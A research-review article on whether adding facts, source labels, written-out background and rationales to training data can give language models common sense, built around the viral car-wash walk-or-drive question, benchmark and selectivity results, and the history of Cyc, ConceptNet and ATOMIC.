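# Adding human context and metadata to training data to give AI models common sense

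## What training text leaves unsaid, and the kinds of context that can be added

A language model is a program that learns to write from a very large collection of text. People wrote most of that text for other people and left out what their readers already knew, so it contains few of the plain facts about objects, places and motives that everyday advice depends on. Researchers have tried several ways of adding some of the missing context, such as a fact, a label or an explanation, to the training data. They hope a model trained on the result will show more common sense.

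A question that spread on social media in February 2026 illustrates the problem: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." The man who posted it on Mastodon had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials. One model explained that starting the car and finding a parking spot would take longer than the walk, which is true but irrelevant, because the car has to be at the car wash. Li and colleagues call such a condition a hidden constraint, meaning that it is unstated but determines the right answer. Here it matters more than the obvious cue, the short distance.

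Some people blamed the question. One reaction quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* calls it a "stupid and unclear example". They are partly right, since the question never mentions where the car is. But the man left that out because any listener would assume it, and people will keep asking questions this way. A model can't ask for clarification every time either, because users would "go crazy", as IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky says in the same article.

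### Having a fact and using it

From here on, "common sense" means both the everyday knowledge about objects, people and situations that most people share but seldom state, and the ability to apply that knowledge when it matters. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, centre their definition on the ability to apply it, describing common sense as "effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in the service of practical goals. They point out that people who tell someone to use a little common sense aren't asking for a recital of facts. A system could win a trivia game about whether a grizzly bear outweighs a wheelbarrow and still have no common sense.

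Jo's small experiment suggests that a model can have a fact and still fail to use it. Jo put the car-wash question, with the distance raised to 100 metres, to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, twenty times under each of several prompts. With no special instructions, the model never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 runs, so it evidently had the fact, although the follow-up question gives away the answer. Telling the model beforehand that the user's Honda was in the driveway raised the share of correct answers to only 30%. Making it write out the situation and the task before answering, with no new facts, raised the share to 85%. This was a pilot with one model and one question, and Jo changed only the prompt, not the training. Still, the results suggest that adding facts may not be enough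 by itself.

The phrase "most people share" also needs care. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, drew on the judgments of 2,046 people about 4,407 statements. Of the people who rated "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed with it, but nearly half disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Anyone who writes down common sense for a model is therefore writing down some group's version of it. People surely agree more about where a car must be to get washed than about a proverb, but they still make mistakes. In Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 71.5% of 10,000 people chose to drive. The others presumably knew that a car doesn't get clean while it sits at home, but didn't use that knowledge.

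### Why writers leave out the obvious

The philosopher Paul Grice described the habit that produces this gap in training text. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he treats talk as a joint effort in which each party contributes what the purpose of the exchange requires, which he calls the cooperative principle. Two of the maxims under it concern quantity: speakers should be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more. Grice compares this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

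Grice had doubts about the second maxim, because too much information might merely waste time. Worse, he thought, it could mislead hearers into looking for some special point in the extra information. This is why a writer who mentioned that the car came along to the car wash would sound odd or sarcastic. In one of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats, one person says "I'm low on gas" and another replies that there is a station around the corner. Neither mentions that the station sells gas or that the car will have to go there.

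Readers fill in what a text leaves unsaid. Psychologists call the result a situation model, which *Tracking the Impact of Age and Dimensional Shifts on Situation Model Updating* defines as a mental representation of the situation in a text, built from the text and the reader's background knowledge. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, use the example "the fish ate the worm". A reader gathers that the fish was probably hungry and that the worm is dead, though neither fact is in the sentence.

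*Perspective taking in language* describes an older experiment that shows how thoroughly readers do this. Participants read "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them". In a later recognition test, they frequently picked a version that ended "beneath it". They had remembered the scene rather than the exact words, and the scene is the same in both versions because a fish that swims under turtles on a log also swims under the log.

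A model in training gets only the words and has to work out the scene from them. It may do this to some degree. Yamakoshi and colleagues traced how single words shifted the reading of an ambiguous pronoun inside some older models, and found preliminary evidence of something like a situation model. But people leave out of their writing what they grasp trivially, as Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) observe in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* For example, people don't write that a house must be bigger than its owner because the owner can walk into it.

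The resulting skew is called reporting bias. People write about what is unusual or interesting and leave out what is obvious, so how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how often it occurs in the world. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured this bias with word counts from about a trillion words of web text, gathered around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times, about four times as often as "breathed" (725,034) and more than four times as often as "hugged" (610,040), although murder is far rarer than breathing or hugging.

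In the United States in 2006, there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but plane crashes appear in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme also list knowledge that is hardly ever stated, perhaps because children acquire it before they can speak. For example, an object cannot be in two places at once, and going somewhere changes where you are. These two facts are almost enough to answer the car-wash question.

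Text still contains indirect evidence of facts too obvious to state. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person normally has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that the speaker expected it to break. A model that sees enough such sentences can learn a good deal that nobody set out to teach it. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks a fact or fails to use one it has, and the two problems may need different remedies. Gordon and Van Durme also note that sports pages over-report matches, and that fiction and encyclopedias have their own distortions. This variation in bias across genres is one argument for telling a model where a text comes from.

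### How a model learns from text

Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks at the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that this token becomes a little more probable. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training pushes down the sum

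L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the bar means "given" and the sum runs over all positions t. L is large when the model gave low probability to what the author in fact wrote.

Added context c goes to the right of the bar, so the model learns to predict the text given the context, p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). If developers also include the tokens of c in the sum, the model learns to produce such context itself. This choice matters for several methods in later sections.

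This procedure rewards a model for learning a fact only when the fact helps predict the next token, not for giving good advice. If most passages about a place around the corner go on to somebody walking there, "walk" is a likely word after "50 meters", and the rare exceptions add little to the total loss. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers for language models, argues that models fail questions like the car-wash one because they have learned the common pattern and, although they "know" that the car must be present, fail to activate that knowledge. This explanation is inferred from which questions the models get wrong, but it fits what Jo saw.

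Training usually runs in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict tokens across a very large general corpus. Midtraining continues on a smaller, more carefully chosen corpus, for instance one rich in mathematics or reliable prose. Fine-tuning uses examples of wanted behaviour, such as questions paired with good answers. Context can be added at any stage, but adding even one sentence to each pretraining document requires an enormous amount of writing, whereas a fine-tuning set may be small enough for people to annotate by hand.

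### One sentence with five kinds of context

A human who reads "I left the car at the car wash and walked to work" understands at once that the car is still at the car wash and that its owner will have to go back for it, though the sentence states neither. Because "walked" appears two words after "car wash", a model that learned only which words occur near each other would become slightly more likely to answer the viral question wrongly. The table uses invented details to show what an annotator, human or machine, might add.

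| Kind of context | Example for "I left the car at the car wash and walked to work" |
|---|---|
| Stated fact | A car wash can clean a car only while the car is there. |
| Source label | Source: personal blog. Date: May 2024. Place: Leeds. Topic: commuting. |
| Written-out background | The writer drove to the car wash and handed the car over. It has to stay there during the cleaning, so the writer went on to work on foot. Work is probably close by. Somebody will have to collect the car later. |
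| A person's explanation | Where is the car now? At the car wash. Why? "If you leave a thing somewhere and walk off, it stays where you left it." |
| Reason for a norm | If the writer asks for the best way home, an assistant should bring up the car, because people make trips to get things done, and a quick route that forgets the errand is no help. |

The stated fact is true whether or not anyone wrote this sentence, so researchers can store it once in a knowledge base (a collection of facts and rules that a program can search or reason with) and use it with any text about car washes. The source label is metadata, meaning structured information about a document. It doesn't describe how car washes work, so if it helps, it does so indirectly, by letting the model treat a diary differently from an advertisement.

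Written-out background applies only to the passage it accompanies. A model usually writes it, because few people have the time. When it spells out both the knowledge and the reasoning behind a text, researchers call it a latent thought. A person's explanation gives the reasons for a particular answer and is usually called a rationale. The reason for a norm tells the model what an assistant should do and why, which a model could miss even if it learned every fact in the table.

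The kinds of context overlap. The background in the table more or less contains the stated fact, and a patient person could have written that background. The kinds differ in who supplies the context, how widely it applies and what the model is meant to learn from it.

### Two claims and three objections

The case for adding context depends on two claims. The first is that people or programs can accurately supply what writers left out, for enough of the text to matter. The second is that the added context changes the model's behavior, so that it recommends driving when the car is needed at the destination and still recommends walking when it isn't.

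The first claim could be true without the second being true. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) reports that Cyc, a project Doug Lenat started in 1984, set out to encode 400 encyclopedia articles along with all the background a reader would need to understand them. Cyc went on to accumulate millions of facts. In 2021, Brachman and Levesque reviewed Cyc and related projects and concluded that the work had not produced a robust system with common sense. Those systems reasoned over stored facts and did not learn from text as language models do, so the conclusion may not apply to language models, but it does mean that the second claim needs its own evidence.

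Davis and Marcus's review of the older projects also raises three objections that still apply. First, experts who write knowledge down by hand are slow and expensive. Second, full coverage is out of reach. A robot waiter must know not to pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, and there is no end of such facts, each rarely written down and rarely needed. Third, untrained contributors blur distinctions that reasoning depends on. In one crowd-built network, "cook" meant both a person and an activity, and both cooks and cakes were listed as things that satisfy hunger.

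## Finding out whether a model lacks common sense, and measuring a change

A model that lacks an everyday fact can learn it from added context, but a model that overlooks a fact it has may instead need examples in which somebody uses the fact to reach a decision. Developers who pay for added context therefore need to identify the model's fault beforehand and check afterwards whether it is gone. The share of right answers is not a good measure for either purpose.

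### The older multiple-choice tests

In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd schema challenge. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the model has to work out what "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase while the grammar stays the same, so the model needs to know something about how objects fit into containers.

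Larger tests followed. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions based on ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts. WinoGrande contains thousands of Winograd-style pronoun puzzles. Other tests cover household tasks, social situations and the likely next step in a story.

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed why good scores on commonsense tests are hard to interpret. The researchers ran four of these tests on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, then deleted the questions and checked how often Gopher still gave the right answer the highest probability.

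| Test | What the model has to pick | Random guess | Answers only | Question and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The right ending for a short story, out of four | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA | The better of two ways to do an everyday task | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Social IQa | How a person feels or what they are like, out of three | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to, out of two | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

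Gopher picked the right ending on HellaSwag more than half the time even with the story hidden, so the right endings evidently read differently from the wrong ones. Larger models were better at exploiting this difference. The smallest model that Hoffmann and colleagues tried scored 25.8% without the stories, which is close to guessing. Some of the apparent improvement in common sense with model size was therefore improvement at spotting likely-sounding answers. Choices that have little to do with common sense, such as the format of the prompt, moved scores by up to 19%.

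Hoffmann and colleagues also extrapolated that a model would need at least 100 trillion parameters to match people on three of the four tests. That forecast now looks too pessimistic. *BrainBench* reports that by March 2026 the best models were close to human scores on most of the older tests. Yet the eight models in that study averaged only 40% on questions of the car-wash type, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. *BrainBench* has just five questions of this type, so the figure is rough, but the contrast with the older tests is large.

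### Right answers for the wrong reason

A right answer to the car-wash question also doesn't necessarily show common sense. In Opper AI's test, 11 of the 53 models correctly recommended driving on a single try. One of them, Sonar from the search company Perplexity, argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In ten more tries, Sonar repeated this argument but recommended walking every time.

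A model might also answer "drive" because it treats driving as the safe answer to any walk-or-drive question. One way to test this is to remove the constraint and ask again. Somebody who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk there, so a model whose original answer depended on the constraint should change its answer, while one that always defaults to driving won't.

Li and colleagues built this comparison into a measure. Let pA be the probability that a model picks the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies. Let pR be the probability that it picks the same action after a small edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

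S = pA − pR

On the main test, Claude Opus 4.6 always picked the required action when the constraint applied, but also picked it in 18% of the cases where the constraint didn't apply. Its selectivity is the difference, 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, where a perfect score is 1. The people who rated the same questions scored 0.867 (roughly 0.96 − 0.10). A model that always answers "drive" would score 1 − 1 = 0, although it would get full marks on an ordinary test of car-wash questions.

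There are two ways to lose points. A model can miss a constraint that applies, at a rate of 1 − pA, or over-apply a constraint that doesn't, at a rate of pR. Averaging the accuracy on both versions gives (1 + S)/2, and a line of algebra shows how far ordinary accuracy departs from this average:

pA − (1 + S)/2 = ½ [pR − (1 − pA)]

For Claude Opus 4.6 the difference is ½ (0.18 − 0) = 0.09. Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates the performance of any model that over-applies constraints more often than it misses them. Training on a corpus full of reminders about hidden requirements could easily produce such a model.

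### How distance changes the answer

Li and colleagues applied the idea at three levels of control. They began with seven open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, and measured how strongly each one leaned towards one word or the other:

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive score means that the model favours walking. At a score of 2.2, "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive". The test covers a car wash and a coffee shop, each at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The coffee-shop score should fall as the distance grows, since people walk to a near café and drive to a far one. If the model's answer depended only on the need for the car, the car-wash score would be negative and the same at every distance, because walking never gets the car there.

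None of the seven models produced the flat line. Each model's car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as its coffee-shop curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) but was lower by a roughly constant amount. Qwen3-32B, for instance, began to favour driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need for the car acted as one more reason to drive, and over short distances the preference for walking outweighed it.

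Six of the models recommended walking at the original distance. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving to the car wash at every distance, but its curve sloped like the others'. It got the question right mainly because it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

These scores capture only the word a model favours immediately after the question, before it has written any reasoning, and they cover only a car wash, a petrol station and a tyre shop. Li and colleagues also varied the price of a cheaper venue that couldn't do the job, and how far somebody would have to carry a heavy purchase. In those tests the constraint had more influence, and most models chose correctly at every price and distance. So a constraint can outweigh the cue, although the models still seem to be weighing one against the other.

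### From 500 prompts to 100 matched pairs

To see how widely the failure spreads, Li and colleagues wrote 500 everyday prompts and ran 14 models ten times on each. They sorted the hidden constraints into five families:

- presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash
- capability: the means can't do the job, as when somebody wants to carry a sofa home on foot
- validity: a precondition fails, as with driving on a flat tyre
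- scope: the place doesn't offer the service, such as tyre repair at a petrol station
- procedure: a step or a time window is missing, for example because the shop is closed

On the 142 basic questions in which a constraint applied, the models averaged 84.2%. Presence constraints were by far the hardest, at 61.5%, while the other families averaged between 81.7% and 93.3%. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong misleading cue ("literally 50 meters from my front door") to 84.3% with a weak one ("about 2 miles away").

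This test was less suited to measuring selectivity. Li and colleagues compared 100 of its prompts with the versions without the constraint and found that only four pairs differed by a minimal edit, so a changed answer might have been due to other differences in wording.

They therefore built 100 new pairs under stricter rules. In one, replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes the constraint and reverses the sensible answer. Five people judged each version independently, and a scenario stayed in only if at least four agreed on the action. Two more people compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 met these rules. Ten models answered each question seven times, and the table shows results for six of the models.

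| | pA (constraint applies) | pR (constraint removed) | Selectivity | pA on presence constraints only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
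| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | not reported |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on ordinary accuracy and fourth on selectivity. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The raters' selectivity figure is somewhat too high because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem, but their figures are more mixed. On average, the ten models chose the required action only 73% of the time on presence constraints, and 46% of the time when the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. But two models got every presence question right when the constraint applied, and two others reached 96%. By July 2026, some models reliably accounted for the need to have the car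 there. In more than a tenth of the cases across all families, though, they still applied a constraint that no longer held. With only 16 presence scenarios, small differences between models mean little.

### Stating the requirement outright

If a model fails because its reasoning leaves out the requirement, stating it in the question should help. Li and colleagues tested this with two more versions of each scenario. One added a clause that states the requirement but not the answer, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". The other added an irrelevant clause of similar length and structure in the same position, such as "the couch has a light gray fabric cover". The irrelevant clause is a control, since any extra clause might make a model read more carefully.

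The placebo had little effect, changing the share of correct answers by between −2.3 and +0.1 percentage points. The real clause added 16 points over the placebo for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The other seven models gained at most 7 points because they had little room to improve. When given the requirement, all ten models got at least 95% right.

This seems to conflict with Jo's pilot, where telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the Honda in the driveway raised the score to only 30%. The results probably differ because the two experiments added different kinds of fact. The Honda's location is background from which a reader could infer that the car must be moved, whereas the clause about the couch states the requirement itself. For training data, this evidence favours adding context that spells out what the situation requires over context that describes the situation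 in more detail.

However, Li and colleagues added the clauses only to questions in which the constraint applied, so they did not test whether stating requirements also makes models over-apply them.

They also tested whether prompting could help by telling four models, for example, to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations they had planned to test reliably improved selectivity, by 4 points. Listing conditions had raised GPT-5.4's score on the 500 prompts by 9 points, but it lowered the model's selectivity on the matched pairs by 4 points. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was missing left its ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, but its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it began to answer as if the constraint always applied.

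Prompting remedies can also be fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) retests Jo's most successful instruction, which makes the model write out the situation and the task first, on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction alone produced the right answer in all 100 tries. Inside two longer prompts of the kind a commercial product uses, it succeeded in 0 of 20 tries with one and 6 of 20 with the other. These results support changing the model through training, although the study asked only one question and never tested a version without the constraint.

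### Whether models already know the constraint

Two studies from the summer of 2026 conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the hidden states of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, to detect whether a question contained an active constraint. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes a question. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, so the hidden states seemed to contain that information.

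They then tried to make the models use it. They ran each question with the constraint spelled out, copied the hidden state at the last word, and pasted that state into the model while it processed the ordinary version. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the odds of the right answer over the tempting one from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. Pasting the same state into questions without the constraint had little effect, which suggests the operation didn't simply force one answer. The same procedure changed almost nothing in GPT-OSS-20B.

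The evidence supports a weaker claim than the title makes. A probe can succeed by detecting differences in wording, and Li, Krishnan and Padman drew their scenarios from the 500-prompt test, where the paired versions usually differed in many words. The probe for Qwen3-14B already reached 80% at layer 3 of 41, early enough to suggest that it relied partly on wording. The pasted state also came from a prompt that stated the constraint. Its success therefore shows that Qwen3-14B can use that information when given it, but not whether the model had worked it out from the ordinary question.

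Their figures on prompting also need caution. They report that every prompt they tried made performance much worse on questions without the constraint, whereas Li and colleagues mostly found changes of a few points on the validated pairs. Grading may explain part of the disagreement. In a check by Li and colleagues, an AI grader given a note describing the constraint wrongly failed 95 of 96 correct answers to the version without the constraint. The paper by Li, Krishnan and Padman also reports an accuracy of −0.02, which is impossible and suggests a calculation error.

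*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 requests that nobody can fulfil, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station, padded with numbers that invite calculation. The more numbers a request contained, the more often the models missed that it was impossible. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided this mistake in 54.8% of cases. Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already defeated a strong model, so this score doesn't show how often Claude Opus 4.7 fails on everyday requests.

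Models often identified the impossibility but complied anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of its replies and avoided the trap in only 27%. Wu and colleagues retested four models on such cases, asking for the fact without the original task. All four answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

This is good evidence that a model can know something and act against it, but only for cases where the model had already mentioned the problem. Wu and colleagues did not retest the replies in which a model never mentioned it, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's replies and 60% of those from ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0. In some of those, the model may not have known the relevant fact. Every request in the set is impossible, so the test also can't show whether a model would wrongly object to possible ones.

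Together with Jo's follow-up question, these studies make it likely that large recent models have the ordinary facts about cars and car washes. They say much less about small models or about rarer facts, such as which repairs a petrol station offers. A developer can check a particular fact by asking about it in several ways, and each pattern of answers suggests different training material:

| What the model does | Likely fault | Material that might help |
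|---|---|---|
| Gets the bare fact wrong | The fact is missing | Plain statements of the fact |
| Gets the bare fact right, but succeeds on the practical question only if the question states the requirement | The model has the fact and doesn't bring it up | Texts that lead from a situation to what it requires |
| Fails even when the question states the requirement | The model doesn't let the fact affect the decision | Worked decisions with reasons |
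| Succeeds, but gives the same answer once the constraint is gone | The model over-applies the constraint | Paired examples with and without it |

The last column lists guesses based on the diagnosis. Even in the first row, one wrong reply may be bad luck, so each question needs several tries.

### Where the newest models stand

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in November, is the most recent broad test. It consists of 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants, so a model can't pass because of one lucky wording.

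The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants in a family. For most everyday purposes, the remaining problem is consistency. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Only 16 of the 544 prompts concern commonsense and physical reasoning, and Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that had tripped up at least one of five recent models. The test is therefore a poor way to detect whether adding context to text has improved common sense.

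Models are much weaker on pictures and video. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents 522 questions about what a scene implies, such as which way the wind is blowing, judging by a flag, or whether two more books would fit on a shelf. People answered 93.1% correctly, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, managed 53.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 managed 44.6%. An answer counts only if it meets every point of a written marking scheme, which lowers scores, but people still fell only about seven points short of a perfect score. Some of this knowledge may be hard to supply as text. A caption can explain that a flag streams downwind, but the model still has to see which way the flag points.

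Published results on matched pairs of car-wash type questions cover only models available in July 2026, and none seem to have appeared for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or other models released since. Testing these newer models on the original question wouldn't settle whether they can handle this type of question, because it has circulated widely online since February and the answer may be in their training data. Li and colleagues warn that this could already have raised some of the scores they reported.

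### What a before-and-after comparison needs

No published study appears to have trained a model on added context and then scored it on matched pairs with and without the constraint. Li, Krishnan and Padman list fine-tuned remedies as untested. They predict that any remedy that changes only what a model writes before answering will make it more cautious but not more selective. This prediction is based on their doubtful prompting figures, but a training experiment could test it.

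Such an experiment would continue training one model on several versions of the same corpus, for example plain text in one run and text with written-out background in another. The runs need equal numbers of tokens and equal computing power. Adding 50 tokens of background to each 200-token document makes the corpus a quarter larger. Training on all of it gives the second model a quarter more training, while stopping at the same number of tokens leaves it with a fifth fewer documents. Each choice favours a different version of the corpus, so it is fairest to report both results.

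Another training run should use meaningless context as a placebo. The simplest way is to give each document the background written for a different one, which keeps the length and style but removes the connection to the document. If the shuffled background works as well as the real one, the benefit doesn't come from supplying what the writer left out. If a stronger model wrote the background, the experimenters should also have it paraphrase the documents without adding anything, then train on the paraphrases. This tests whether the benefit comes only from better-written text.

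Each version needs several training runs with different seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the documents. Runs that differ only in their seed still get different scores, so one run of each version isn't enough to separate the effect of the context from this noise.

The number of test questions limits precision too. On 100 pairs, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's selectivity ran from 0.74 to 0.89. Comparing the same scenarios before and after a change narrows the uncertainty, but in the prompting trial it was usually still 3 to 7 points in either direction. Detecting a gain of 2 points, or any gain on presence constraints alone, requires a much larger set of questions.

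The experimenters should score every question both with and without the constraint and report pA, pR and the difference between them. They should also count how many answers changed in each direction. Wu and colleagues point out that a gain in the success rate equals the share of questions rescued minus the share newly lost. A 5-point gain could mean that 5% of questions were rescued and none lost, or that 25% were rescued and 20% lost, and the second would worry anyone who relies on the model. A grader should see only the question, the correct answer and the reply, because a note about the constraint can distort the grading.

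Finally, the test needs types of constraint that the training context never mentioned. A model trained on a thousand explanations of why cars, boats and bicycles must be present for repair may do well on presence questions because it has learned the answer to that kind of question. The five families can be used to check for this. The training context can cover constraints of capability, scope and procedure but leave out presence, which is then used for the test. If pA rises on the presence questions and pR does not change, the model has learned to look for requirements that nobody pointed out to it.

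## Writing down everyday facts and rules as training material

The most direct way to supply the everyday knowledge that writers leave out is to write it down. Decades before language models existed, AI researchers began encoding common sense as statements in a logical language and having programs draw conclusions from them, as Davis describes in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (2017). Researchers have since turned such facts into text and questions to train language models.

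### Cyc, a knowledge base written by hand

Cyc is the largest and best-known attempt to write common sense down by hand. Doug Lenat, who started it in 1984, believed that a program can learn only things close to what it already knows. His plan, described in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), was for people to write roughly a million rules by hand, so that from the mid-1990s the program would know enough to learn the rest by reading.

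The rules include "You have to be awake to eat" and "You cannot remember events that have not happened yet". Another rule is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table.

Cyc's staff looked for these facts in random pieces of text, at points where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". A reader knows that the wet head belongs to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", the wet thing belongs to the barn. From this sentence a staff member would work as follows:

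1. Write down the facts that settle the question: horses have heads, barns have roofs, and barns don't have heads.
2. Generalise each fact as far as it stays true in ordinary cases, for example to "animals have heads".
3. Add related facts, such as that an animal has one head and keeps it for life.
4. Translate everything into CycL, Cyc's logical language.
5. Choose the contexts in which each statement holds, with the help of software that points out clashes with existing statements.

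In Cyc, a context is a group of statements that share the same assumptions. For example, "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" assumes enough light and no open-heart surgery. By 2023, Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, covering periods, places, cultures and fictional worlds. It could list several Jedi in the Star Wars context and answer that none exist in the real world.

Cyc answers questions by chaining rules together. Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc assumes that the person isn't smiling and looks for a contradiction. A daughter is one's child, people love their children, a first step is a real accomplishment, the accomplishments of people we love make us happy, and happy people smile. The assumption contradicts this chain, so Cyc has an argument that the person is smiling. The argument falls short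 of a proof because each rule is true only by default, unless something in the situation overrides it.

This kind of search is slow, so using the facts was a large engineering problem. To speed up the search, Cyc's programmers wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, each fast at one type of problem, such as whether one place lies inside another. The general-purpose module timed out on over a million queries in a row. When the team switched it off, Cyc lost nothing and sometimes ran slightly faster.

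### What Cyc cost and what it achieved

In 1995, Lenat reported that the Cyc project had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written rules in 100 person-years. Liu's retrospective, *Cyc*, puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. That is roughly seven dollars and eight minutes of work per rule, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

These figures also suggest that Lenat's plan failed at its second step. The project produced about 10,000 rules per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 over the whole project. The number should have risen far more if Cyc had begun to learn by reading. The comparison is rough because some rules are worth more than others. For example, Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and a single rule that most occupations don't overlap saved the staff from writing a million rules like "Surgeons are rarely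 masons".

Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

Outsiders, however, could hardly tell how much common sense Cyc had. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, presumes that nearly all of Cyc's statements are true, since people wrote them by hand. Measuring how much of common sense they cover is harder, because nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of everyday inferences. Cyc's developers had published few examples of its reasoning, and most of those involved little more than sorting things into categories. Davis reports that AI researchers regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", but he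 wanted a proper evaluation in case they were neglecting something useful.

### Cheaper collections, and models that extend them

ConceptNet, the network of everyday facts behind the CommonsenseQA test, began with contributions from volunteers. It stores each fact as a triple of two terms and the relation between them, such as (dog, HasA, tail). *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) reports over 21 million triples, but 18.1 million of them come from the online dictionary Wiktionary, which mainly contributes vocabulary in many languages. The everyday facts from volunteers and online games are among the remaining three million or so.

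ATOMIC, a 2019 collection, covers events. Crowd workers read common events taken from text, such as "PersonX is hungry", and wrote what the person would want next, what they needed to do beforehand, how others would react and so on. Asking people directly avoids some of the reporting bias in ordinary writing. ATOMIC has 793,300 triples about 24,300 events, and a second version, ATOMIC-2020, has about 1.25 million triples.

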